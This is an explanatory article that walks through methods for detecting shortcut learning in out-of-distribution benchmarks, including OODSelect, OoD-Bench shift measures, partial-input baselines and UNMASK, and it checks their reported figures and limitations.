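The team applied OODSelect to six datasets, treating two hospitals in one of them separately. For the chest X-rays, they trained models on four public collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth. The last column of the table below gives the Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models affect it less.

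| Dataset and OOD test | Models | OOD examples | Correlation on all of them | Largest subset at -0.3 or below | Pearson on the subset | Spearman on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new collection | 1,800 | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (75%) | -0.46 | -0.32 |
| CivilComments, other groups mentioned | 710 | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (50%) | -0.96 | -0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (40%) | -0.62 | 0.28 |
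| VLCS (five kinds of object), new photo collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | -0.33 | -0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (25%) | -0.54 | -0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife), new camera location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | -0.40 | -0.54 |
| PACS (seven kinds of object), sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | -0.30 | 0.35 |

The most striking case is the X-rays, for which the paper's main chart gives a correlation of 0.86 on the full set and -0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. Its appendix gives the 0.85 and -0.46 shown here. With either pair of figures, the upward trend in the full set depends on the quarter of the images that were not selected. Smaller selections reverse the trend more sharply, with correlations of -0.99 on 30,000 X-rays and -0.77 on 1,000 Terra Incognita photographs. PACS has only a small subset, and the team warns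 that such small or noisy selections may not be informative.

The subset sizes are approximate. On CivilComments, the correlation was -0.96 for a subset of 25,000 comments and 0.98 for the next size tried, 50,000, so the largest qualifying subset could be anywhere between those sizes.

The team also says that its conclusions hold with the Spearman correlation. They do for the X-rays, but not for two of the selections in the table, PACS and Camelyon17's hospital 5. In both, models with higher ID accuracy tend to rank higher on the selected examples, so the negative Pearson correlation must come from a minority of models with extreme scores. If both correlations must be -0.3 or lower, the largest subset for hospital 5 shrinks from 60,000 images to 15,000, and the largest for PACS from 250 to 20. The X-ray, CivilComments, VLCS and Terra Incognita subsets stay the same size, and the one for hospital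 4 shrinks only to 30,000.

Earlier results on Camelyon17 varied with which models were plotted, and here a different set of models gives strong positive Pearson correlations on the full test sets. The selected subsets also depend on which models are used.

### Hard examples and distant examples

A simpler explanation would be that OODSelect just picks hard examples. To check, the team compared the selected examples with random ones and with those that the most models got wrong.

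| Test | Examples selected | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 10,000 | -0.99 | 0.84 | -0.37 |
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | -0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,000 | -0.77 | 0.89 | -0.24 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,000 | -0.12 | 0.89 | -0.12 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 500 | -0.87 | 0.82 | -0.51 |
| PACS | 250 | -0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

Random selections mostly keep the full set's strong positive correlation, so making the test smaller doesn't reverse it. The team reports that the correlation on the most often misclassified examples is near zero and rarely negative, and concludes that OODSelect distinguishes shortcuts from difficulty.

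The appendix shows a less clear separation. The most misclassified X-rays have a correlation of exactly 0.00 for every selection of up to 1,000 images, probably because every model got all of them wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. For selections of 2,500 to 10,000 X-rays, where accuracy does vary, the correlation is between -0.30 and -0.44. On Terra Incognita, OODSelect does no better than picking the hardest photographs once the selection reaches 2,000. On hospital 5, the 2,500 most misclassified images have a Spearman correlation of -0.74, while the 2,500 that OODSelect picks have one of +0.26.

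Wrong test labels could explain some of this. If there are two classes, a model that classifies 95% of images correctly will agree with the label on only 5% of similar images whose labels are wrong, while a model that classifies 70% correctly will agree on 30%. Better models therefore score lower on mislabelled examples even when there is no shortcut. It would be sensible to have people relabel a sample of the selected examples before treating the subset as evidence of a shortcut.

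The team also tried selecting the OOD examples that differ most from the ID data, as measured by the image-and-text model CLIP. This often produced a positive correlation, sometimes higher than that of a random selection. The ten most distant PACS sketches had a correlation of 0.52. The paper contrasts this with OODSelect's -0.92 on ten VLCS photographs, which come from a different dataset. On ten PACS sketches, OODSelect reached -0.48, still far below 0.52. Distance is a poor way to find examples on which better models do worse, because a shortcut can still give the right answer on an image that looks unusual.

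### Could the search find reversals by chance?

In the invented table, 8 of the 28 pairs have a negative correlation, although nothing in it represents a shortcut. A search through far more subsets will surely find some with a negative correlation by chance, and effects that arise by chance can be large.

If 1,080 models, 60% of the number in the X-ray experiment, were each right or wrong at random on 2,000 examples, correctness on about half of the examples would correlate negatively with ID accuracy by chance. Each correlation would be tiny, about -0.02 on average, but they add up, so accuracy across those 1,000 or so examples would have a correlation of roughly -0.6 with ID accuracy. These figures are calculated from the normal distribution and don't come from the study.

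Examples found by luck would have a correlation of about zero on new models, so the team split its models into three groups. It used 60% to search for examples, 20% to choose between versions of the search, and the last 20% to compute the correlations it reports. A correlation of -0.99 on models that played no part in the search cannot come from this kind of luck.

Models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so a random split could still be too easy. The team therefore also ran the search on some families of networks and tested the result on others, for instance with all the ResNets on one side of the split. This changed the strength of the correlation on the X-rays but not the conclusion. All the models still learned from the same training data, so they probably share its shortcuts.

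The team also checked whether the search keeps finding the same examples. They ran a separate search for each selection size and measured the overlap between successive selections with the Jaccard index, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. For random selections of 1,000 and 1,250 Terra Incognita photographs, the index would be about 0.10, and the highest possible value is 0.80. The team rescaled the index so that random selections score 0 and pairs in which the larger selection contains all of the smaller one score 1. The overlap was greater than random on all the datasets. This shows that the results are stable, but the selected examples could still have nothing in common with each other.

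The search selected examples from the full OOD set, and the team computed the correlation on those same examples, using models held out from the search. The result therefore applies to these particular X-rays and doesn't show how many of the hospital's next 70,000 would behave the same way. Splitting the examples wouldn't be simple, because OODSelect returns a list, not a rule that can sort new images. A tester could train a classifier to recognise the selected examples in one half of the test set, use it to pick examples from the other half, and check whether the correlation there is also negative.

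The search also doesn't always find a reversal. On PACS it found almost nothing, even with more models than were used for the X-rays, as we would expect if the method responds to real structure in the data.

### How to read the size of a subset

In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, tells Jarvis that the model that is best on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. This is a strong conclusion to draw from those two percentages, which are the shares for PACS and the X-rays.

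The correlations support a weaker claim. A correlation of -0.46 leaves about four fifths of the variation between models unexplained, so the model with the best ID accuracy may not be the worst on those 55,000 X-rays. On the PACS subset, the Spearman correlation is positive.

The size of a subset can also be misleading, because examples on which all models do equally well don't affect the correlation. In the invented table, every model gets example 1 right and example 8 wrong. Adding both to examples 6 and 7 leaves the correlation at -0.94, and the subset now covers half of the test, although only two examples cause the reversal. A search for a large subset is therefore likely to include many neutral examples like these. Some of the 55,000 X-rays may be neutral, and the correlation can't show how many. Reporting how far accuracy falls between the weakest and the strongest models on the subset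 would help show whether the failure matters in practice.

The preprint's abstract says that the rising line is often an artifact of pooling different kinds of examples. The abstract of the conference version, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, makes the weaker claim that it can be one.

### Finding out what the examples have in common

OODSelect selects examples without identifying a shortcut. In the team's pictures from Terra Incognita, the excluded photographs show centred bobcats in daylight, as in much of the training data, while the selected ones are infrared or show partly hidden bobcats. This difference suggests a shortcut, but the bobcats in the selected photographs may also just be harder to recognise.

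The team used the patient and diagnosis information that came with the X-rays to compare the selected images with the full set. The share of images without any abnormality was nearly the same, at 39% and 38%, so the reversal doesn't come from a different mix of answers. The two sets had statistically significant differences in sex, race, support devices (a category that includes chest tubes) and "pleural other", a label for various conditions of the lining around the lungs. "Pleural other" rose from 61% in the full set to 68% in the selection.

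The difference is only seven points, despite the large change in correlation, partly because the selected images make up most of the full set. If the 68% refers to the 55,000 images, the share among those left out must be about 38%. But 61% is surprisingly high for a leftover category, so it may be unwise to rely much on these figures. Even a real difference would only suggest a possible shortcut. Showing that models rely on tubes, for example, would require comparing their accuracy on similar patients with and without a tube.

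For three of the photo and drawing datasets, the team used AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the ID images. One model wrote a caption for each image, another proposed phrases that fitted the selected images better, and a third scored how well each phrase fitted. The team calls the results inconsistent. For Terra Incognita, the phrases included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible for outdoor cameras. For VLCS, which has ordinary photographs of things such as cars and dogs, one phrase was "x-ray or radiographic". For the PACS sketches, the phrases included extreme weather.

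The comparison may be part of the problem, because the captions came from 200 selected OOD images and 200 ID images, so a phrase could describe any difference between the two sources. Comparing the selected OOD images with the unselected OOD images would be more relevant. Some shortcuts may also have no description. For example, the team points out that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have so far been unable to see.

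### Using the method on a new test

The search takes a lot of computation for anyone who doesn't already have hundreds of models. The team kept adding models until one more changed the full-set correlation by less than 1%, which took about 610 models for Camelyon17 and 1,010 for VLCS. It then trained more, up to 4,200 for one dataset. The team estimates that reproducing the experiments takes 106 to 350 hours on a graphics processor for each dataset. It has published the subsets for the benchmarks in the study, so only testers with a new dataset would have to run the search themselves.

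The published subsets may also be of little use for testing models trained on other data. When the team tested vision-language models without training them on these tasks, ID accuracy always correlated positively with accuracy on the selected examples. The lowest values ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. This doesn't show that such models are robust, since neither set of images is clearly ID or OOD for them.

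The team recommends running the search on every new OOD benchmark and treating any large subset as a separate test. A score on the subset should never be reported alone, because a method can raise it by making the model worse at the task, as model P in the invented table shows by getting both selected examples right. The team asks for methods that improve accuracy both on the subset and on average, which would rule this out.

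If the search finds no subset, the test may still contain a shortcut. For example, when every patient with a collapsed lung in a test has a tube, the search has no untreated cases to select. The search can also miss a shortcut that all the models use to the same extent. In the earlier two-feature example, the weak and strong versions of model B both rely on the shortcut and score 50% when it is reversed. Accuracy on those examples doesn't fall as ID accuracy rises, so OODSelect wouldn't favor them if it were run only on B models.

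## Measuring how far the test data differ from the training data

Searching for examples on which better models do worse takes hundreds of trained models. Comparing the training and test data directly takes much less computation and doesn't need a list of shortcuts either. But the two datasets can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with a shortcut.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

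*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of difference between training and test data. Diversity shift comes from features that appear in only one dataset, such as a new drawing style. Correlation shift comes from features that appear in both but go with different labels in each.

Let z be a feature that doesn't determine the label y, and let p and q be the probabilities in the training and test data. Then

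diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz,

where S contains the feature values that occur in only one dataset and T those that occur in both. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either dataset. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and both assume that each class is equally common in training and test, which reweighting can arrange.

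In this invented example, half of the X-rays in each dataset show a collapsed lung.

| Feature | Share of training images | Share of test images | Collapsed lungs among them, training | Collapsed lungs among them, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Ordinary tube | 50% | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| New type of tube | 0% | 20% | | 50% |

Only the new tube counts towards diversity shift, which is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. For images with the ordinary tube, the probability of a collapsed lung falls by 0.4 and that of no collapse rises by 0.4, so the absolute changes sum to 0.8 over the labels. The sum is also 0.8 for images without a tube. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × 2 × √(0.5 × 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.36.

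A feature that only becomes more or less common counts towards neither measure. Suppose 45% of training images show a tube, 45% clearly show none, and 10% leave out the part of the chest where a tube would be. In the test data, the shares are 10%, 10% and 80%. In both datasets, 90% of patients with a visible tube have a collapsed lung, as do 10% of those clearly without one and half of the rest. Both shifts are then zero, but the accuracy of a model that looks only for the tube drops from 86% to 58%.

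### How a network estimates the shifts

Images don't come with a list of their features, so Ye and colleagues let a network find some:

1. Train the network to tell which dataset an example comes from, given the image and its label. The network first reduces each image to eight numbers, which serve as its features.
2. Estimate how densely each dataset fills the space of those features, both overall and for each label.
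3. Sample 10,000 points from this space. Points where one dataset's density is almost zero count towards diversity shift, and points where both densities are high enough count towards correlation shift.

The network needs the label because a feature can change its meaning without becoming more or less common. The appendix of *OoD-Bench* gives these estimates, with standard errors over five runs:

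| Dataset | Main change in the test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style of picture | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and digit | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
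| NICO, a forerunner of NICO++ | Link between scene and object | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNetV2 | New images collected in a similar way | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

In most of the datasets, almost all of the shift is of one kind. The Camelyon17 estimate is above the theoretical maximum of 1, and its error is so large that the estimate is of little use.

The estimates also depend on the network and how long it trains. On Colored MNIST, five estimates from one network ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 epochs and from 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000. On PACS, one estimate of diversity shift was 2.68. Ye and colleagues prove that the features converge as a network becomes infinitely wide, but their proof doesn't make a single run of an ordinary network reliable.

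For three datasets, we can compare the estimate with the shift their makers built in. We calculated the middle column below, which is not from the paper, by applying the formula to the known shortcut alone with the published proportions. For Colored MNIST, we used a controlled version and assumed that the published settings are the shares of digits with a given colour.

| Dataset | Correlation shift built in | Estimate |
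|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colour reversed | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| NICO | 0.86 | 0.24 |

The estimate is fairly close for colour, which a network finds easily. It also fell steadily to zero as Ye and colleagues made the test colours more like the training colours, while two general measures of distance between datasets hardly changed. But NICO has the largest built-in shift of the three and the smallest estimate. With only 4,080 photographs, the network may not have learned to recognise the scenes. Its features may also partly identify the object. If they identified it perfectly, the features would determine the label in both datasets, and the estimate would be zero however much the link between scene and object had changed.

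### When the estimates mislead

Shortcuts can fail even when the correlation shift is zero. OODSelect found that better models do worse on about a quarter of the Terra Incognita test photographs, yet the estimated correlation shift is 0.00. This may be because the formula compares whole combinations of features. If every image from a new hospital carries that hospital's mark, no combination occurs in both the training and test data. Diversity shift is then 1 and correlation shift is 0, whether the link between the tubes and the diagnosis holds, disappears or reverses.

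A high correlation shift is hard to interpret too. ImageNetV2 has a higher estimated shift than CelebA, but Miller and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between models' accuracy on ImageNet and their accuracy on ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 should therefore be a poor test for shortcuts by the criterion of Salaudeen and colleagues. ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave relatively few images for estimating each class's density, which may inflate the estimated shift.

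The network also doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a feature that belongs to the task. In the earlier two-feature example, removing the shortcut produces a correlation shift of about 0.30 on the feature that changes. Removing the task feature instead produces a shift of the same size, but model A's accuracy is then 50% and model B's is 76%, so the test favours model B, which uses the shortcut. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the features determining the label have the same relation to it in both datasets.

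### Training methods on each kind of shift

Ye and colleagues also compared standard training with 15 methods meant to improve generalization. A method gained a point for each dataset where it clearly beat standard training and lost a point for each dataset where it did clearly worse.

RSC and MMD each scored +2 on the four datasets with mostly diversity shift, but -1 on the three with mostly correlation shift. Group DRO and VREx each scored -1 on the first group and +1 on the second. No method beat standard training on both kinds of shift. Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores, calculated from the published tables, is about -0.1, so a method's score on one kind of shift barely helps predict its score on the other.

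Most of the differences behind these scores are small. The best methods beat standard training by 0.3 percentage points on CelebA and 2.2 on NICO. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 60.2%, compared with 29.9% for standard training. MMD gained a point toward its score there with an accuracy of 50.7%, about what guessing between the two classes would achieve.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests why results differ between benchmarks. The shortcuts in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds are simple and change a lot, which suits methods that use group information, whereas the shifts in collections like DomainBed are subtler. The paper also shows that the size of the shift doesn't determine how much a shortcut harms accuracy. With 500 training examples from its version of Colored MNIST, standard training was 13 points less accurate than training on grey images, but with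 2,000 examples the gap was only 3 points.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues) uses a different pair of measures. One of them, covariate shift, is how much the images themselves differ. In its simplest form it is ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx, where x is the whole image. Unlike diversity shift, it also counts images that merely become more or less common. In the example with the incomplete X-rays, this formula gives 0.7 for the tube alone.

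Concept shift is how often the labelling rules of the two datasets disagree. Zhang and colleagues calculate this share on the training images and on the test images, and report the smaller and the larger value. They prove two limits on a model's test error:

test error ≤ training error + covariate shift + smaller concept shift

test error ≥ larger concept shift − covariate shift − training error.

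If the labelling rule changes between the training and test data (concept shift), no training method can be expected to learn the new rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift and a small concept shift. NICO++ does best on both, at 0.338 for covariate shift and 0.152 to 0.192 for concept shift. PACS has nearly the same covariate shift, 0.325, but a concept shift of 0.434 to 0.537.

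The high concept shift for PACS looks odd next to its correlation shift of zero, since a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog". This may be because Zhang and colleagues estimate the labelling rule for each part of the data with a model trained on that part. A model trained on photographs can mislabel sketches even if the correct rule is the same for both.

Preferring low concept shift is therefore risky when the aim is to expose shortcuts. Suppose one model learns from X-rays where tubes accompany collapsed lungs, and another from X-rays where tubes accompany healthy ones. If both models rely on tubes, they will disagree on nearly every image. The estimated concept shift will be close to 1, which counts against the benchmark, even though reversing the link between tubes and collapsed lungs is a good way to expose the shortcut. NICO++'s low concept shift is consistent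 with its negative K in the study by Bell and colleagues.

### Choosing distant and difficult test sets

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used distance to choose test sets for language tasks. Their suite, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one large and varied in-distribution dataset and three out-of-distribution sets. They discard candidates too similar in meaning to the in-distribution data. If several from the same text source remain, they keep only the one on which a model trained on the in-distribution data loses the most accuracy.

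The similarity scores come from SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors are averaged over each dataset and the averages compared, with a score of 100 meaning that they point in the same direction. For sentiment analysis, the in-distribution (ID) data are Amazon reviews, on which the tested model scores 90.9%.

| Candidate | Text source | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy | Chosen? |
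|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6% | No |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 57.3 | 47.4% | Yes |
| Yelp | Product reviews | 49.2 | 89.3% | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7% | No |
| SST | Film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2% | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9% | Yes |

Similarity doesn't predict accuracy well here, just as distance in CLIP's representation didn't predict well which examples better models do worse on. DynaSent is the second most similar candidate but also the hardest. IMDb is much less similar, but the model does better on it than on Amazon, probably in part because IMDb has no neutral reviews.

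The question-answering part of BOSS shows how the rule can fail for shortcuts. Its in-distribution dataset is SQuAD, and its out-of-distribution datasets are AdversarialQA, NewsQA and SearchQA, three of the tests that Štefánik and colleagues compared with shortcut reliance.

| Test | Score of a model trained on SQuAD | Tau with the reliance ranking |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 63.8 | 0.75 |
| AdversarialQA | 51.2 | 0.76 |
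| SearchQA | 37.5 | 0.25 |

Of the three tests, SearchQA causes the largest drop but is the worst at ranking models by how much they rely on shortcuts. Favouring tests that cause large drops would therefore mean favouring the least useful of the three.

Yuan and colleagues also plotted ID against OOD performance. OOD performance rose linearly with ID performance on more than half of the 15 OOD sets. OOD accuracy fell steadily as ID accuracy rose on only one set, AdvCivil, which the team made by altering online comments from the ID dataset to fool a model. They suggest that the alterations removed shortcuts while preserving the meaning. If so, AdvCivil exposes shortcuts because of how the comments were altered, even though they come from the same source as the training data.

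### More recent uses

*ODP-Bench* (2025) examines a related problem, predicting how well a model will do on out-of-distribution data. It compares ten prediction methods on 29 test sets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods work for some shifts, such as artificial image corruptions, but not for all the complex shifts in real data. Even an accurate prediction wouldn't show whether a model gets its answers from a shortcut.

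More varied training data can also introduce a shortcut. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), a clinical expert named scanners as the main source of variety in X-ray data, but when the researchers added images from another scanner to the training set, the models learned a shortcut.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of diversity shift to tables of numbers. They removed a connected region from the middle of the training data and used it as the test set. They couldn't measure the shift directly, so they used a model's drop in performance as a stand-in and searched for regions where the drop was large. On the 22 datasets they kept for comparison, a model built from smooth curves lost less performance than LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees. Because they searched for regions that were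 hard to predict, a large drop doesn't independently confirm a large shift.

Testers can also choose the difference in advance. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) adds coloured squares to images to control correlation shift, and keeps some subclasses, such as sunflowers and tulips, out of training to create diversity shift. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how things move, splits existing data by a chosen characteristic and holds back the unusual cases for testing. The tester then knows what changed, but a shortcut unrelated to the chosen difference can work just as well in the test as in training.

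## Looking for shortcuts that nobody has listed

A tester can look for unlisted shortcuts by hiding the part of each example that the task depends on. If a model can still find the answer, something in the rest of the example reveals it, even if nobody knows what. Researchers call such a model a partial-input baseline. This check is simpler than measuring how far two datasets differ, which doesn't show whether a model could exploit any of the differences.

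### Answering with half the question

In natural language inference, a model labels a second sentence by whether it follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, on SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs based on photo captions. The model scored 89.4% with both sentences. The same network trained on the second sentences alone scored 61.6%, while guessing gives 33.3%. Nobody can tell whether "The man is asleep" contradicts a sentence they haven't seen, so the wording of the second sentences must hint at the label.

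The hints come from how people wrote the sentences. An easy way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always in a contradiction. Another easy way seems to be to say that the people in the caption are sleeping, since 86% of the pairs with "is sleeping" are contradictions. Vague wording such as "an animal" or "is outside" tends to mean that the second sentence follows from the first.

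The 61.6% doesn't identify these phrases. To find them, Román Jaimes gives each two-word phrase a score for each label:

score = ln(number of examples with both the phrase and the label) × ln(P(label | phrase) / P(label)).

For "nobody is" and contradiction, the score is ln(1,784) × ln(3) ≈ 8.2. "In the" is far more common, with 33,127 occurrences, but only 42% of them are in contradictions, so it scores about 2.2. An older version of the score uses the count instead of its logarithm and puts "in the" at the top of the list.

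A high partial-input score shows that the data contains cues, but a model trained on both sentences may not use them. Román Jaimes suggests that any model with an accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% is probably relying on spurious correlations, but a model could also score 55% by comparing the two sentences badly.

His other experiment is more informative. A language model rewrote the first sentence of 468 pairs so that the label changed, and left the second sentence unchanged. A model that ignores the first sentence gives the same answer to both versions, so it can never get both right. Before any correction, ELECTRA-Small got both right for 63.5% of the pairs, so it must have used the first sentence for at least those pairs. If its errors had been independent and as rare as on SNLI, the figure would have been about 80% (0.894²). The shortfall is consistent with some reliance on the phrases,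 but the rewritten pairs may just be harder.

### Running the check on a robustness test

To apply this to an OOD test, a tester can:

1. Train a partial-input model on the original training data, with the same part missing from every example.
2. Score it on held-out ID examples. If it does no better than guessing, it has learned no cue to look for in the new test.
3. Run it, without further training, on the OOD test with the same part missing, and compare its score with that of always giving the most common label there.

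Suppose the SNLI model from above scored 45% on a new test of 1,000 pairs, evenly divided among the three labels. Guessing would score 33.3%, give or take about 3 points, so the old cues would still help on the new test. Training a partial-input model on the OOD data instead would measure something else, because that model could find cues that the models under test never had a chance to learn.

A test can rank models correctly even if a model that sees only the shortcut beats chance on it. In the earlier two-feature example, such a model scores 84.1% on the ID test and 66% at the break-even point, where models A and B tie. If it scores between 50% and 66% on a test, the shortcut helps B somewhat, but the test still correctly ranks A first. A tester can't calculate this threshold for a real dataset, but the example suggests treating the partial-input score as a matter of degree.

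The same idea works for other formats. A tester can show a language model only the answer choices of a multiple-choice question, or ask a vision-language model about an image without showing it the image. These models are usually pretrained on undisclosed data, so a high score could also come from general knowledge or from having seen the test.

A score far below chance also needs attention. A model that never sees the image can score this low on VQA-CP, where the usual training answers are rare in the test set. Relying on those answers lowers the score on such a test, but methods can still exploit the test by favouring answers that were rare in training, as they did on VQA-CP.

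### Shortcuts that need both parts

A test may still contain a shortcut when a partial-input model scores no better than chance, because the shortcut may depend on how the parts of the input relate. Suppose "never" appears in half of the first sentences and, independently, in half of the second ones, and a pair is labeled a contradiction only when exactly one of its sentences contains the word. Neither sentence alone then helps predict the label, but a program that checks both for "never" can get every answer right without understanding either.

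*UNMASK* found a very similar pattern when it searched the sentence pairs of MultiNLI for shortcuts. Its program checks whether exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". Nine of the ten cues it selected use both sentences, and the other uses only the second. A model given only the second sentence can't count the words that the two share, though shared words were the cue with the largest effect on BERT's predictions.

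Some tasks also have no obvious part to hide. If a tester blacked out the lungs in a chest X-ray to see whether a model still recognised a collapsed lung, the black area would hide much of any chest tube too, because the tube ends inside the chest.

### From a proposed cue to an edited sentence

*UNMASK* searches for shortcuts automatically and then tests whether a particular model uses them:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. On MultiNLI, this produced 625 candidates.
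2. **Clean up.** The pipeline repairs faulty code and removes duplicates and patterns whose code can't be repaired, which left 172 candidates.
3. **Screen.** It tests whether each pattern goes with a label more often than chance would explain, allowing for the large number of tests, and then repeats the test on separate examples. From the patterns that pass both times, it keeps the ten with the highest scores.
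4. **Check reliance.** It applies the screen described earlier, which looks at whether the model overpredicts a label when the cue wrongly points to it. All ten patterns passed.
5. **Edit.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. A pattern counts as a confirmed shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

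The statistical screen uses the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label with the cue divided by the odds without it. Contradictions make up 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence and roughly 28% of the rest. The published odds ratio is 2.86. The table shows six of the ten patterns. The changes in probability appear to be for BERT.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change when removed | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
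|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | -15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | -11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly one sentence has "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" | Contradicts | 5.58 | -8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | -7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first; "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.35 | -6.7 | Yes | No |
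| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first; "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | -7.4 | No | No |

The edits confirmed nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Two models trained on the same data can therefore rely on different cues, so a list of patterns in the training data does not show which ones a particular model uses as shortcuts.

*UNMASK* takes the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses the cue. But removing this cue changed the probability more than removing the cue in the row above, which did pass the significance test. The cue in the last row occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to reach significance.

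In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. However, edits can change more than the cue. When an example contains several cues, the pipeline usually removes them together, so each figure is an upper limit on what one cue contributes.

### Shortcuts and features of the task

As a control, the team ran the method on film reviews, where it expected to find no shortcuts. The statistical screen selected lists of words such as "bad" and "excellent", which predict whether a review is positive. None of the 13 lists that the team could test on two datasets passed the editing step. This result is useful, but it was fairly easy to get and doesn't show that the model ignores such words, because an edit that removes "excellent" and keeps the review positive will probably put another word of praise in its place.

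The results on CivilComments are harder to accept as they stand. All ten cues passed, and a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Removing these words, together with any other cues present, lowered BERT's predicted probability that a comment was toxic by about 67 points. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a model should use them. The editing step can show that a model depends on a cue, but a person still has to decide whether the cue belongs to the task.

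The proposal and screening steps also work on a benchmark without any model to test, which is closer to what someone judging a test set needs. *UNMASK* applied them to RewardBench2, which tests whether a model that scores answers prefers the same ones people do. In the Focus part, nine of the ten strongest cues involved features like length and formatting, not particular words. In the instruction-following part, none of the 95 candidate cues passed the screening. The team notes that this part may have no surface cues, or only cues that the code can't express.

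### From a model's mistakes to its shortcuts

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions about photographs from four existing benchmarks, picked out those GPT-4o got wrong, and looked for misleading features that might explain the errors.

| Stage | Questions left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 55,911 | |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 | 20% |
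| GPT-4o blamed a misleading feature | 1,717 | 15% |
| People agreed | 194 | 11% |
| Generated images supported the explanation | 124 | 64% |

People rejected almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's explanations. The prompt may partly explain this, since it told the model that the error was "most likely due to spurious correlation" and asked for the two likeliest features. It is easy to get suggested causes from a language model, but this rejection rate gives little reason to trust them without a check.

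In the last stage, the team generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. For example, if an umbrella had led a model to say it was raining, all 20 images would show sunny weather, and ten would include an umbrella. The team kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the images with the feature.

With only ten images per group, some features could pass by luck. If a feature had no effect and a model had a 50% chance of getting each image right, the model would show a gap of that size 13% of the time, and at least one of three models would do so about 34% of the time. If the chance of getting each image right were 80%, at least one of the three would show the gap 22% of the time. These figures come from a calculation that assumes every answer is independent, not from the study. They suggest that most of the 124 features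 are real, because 64% is well above what chance would produce, but that a few dozen might not be. Testing the 124 again on newly generated images would make it clearer which are real.

Some of the 124 also don't fit the definition of a shortcut used here. The benchmark includes errors such as mistaking a mannequin for a person or a scarf for a stuffed toy, which may be ordinary failures to recognise an object.

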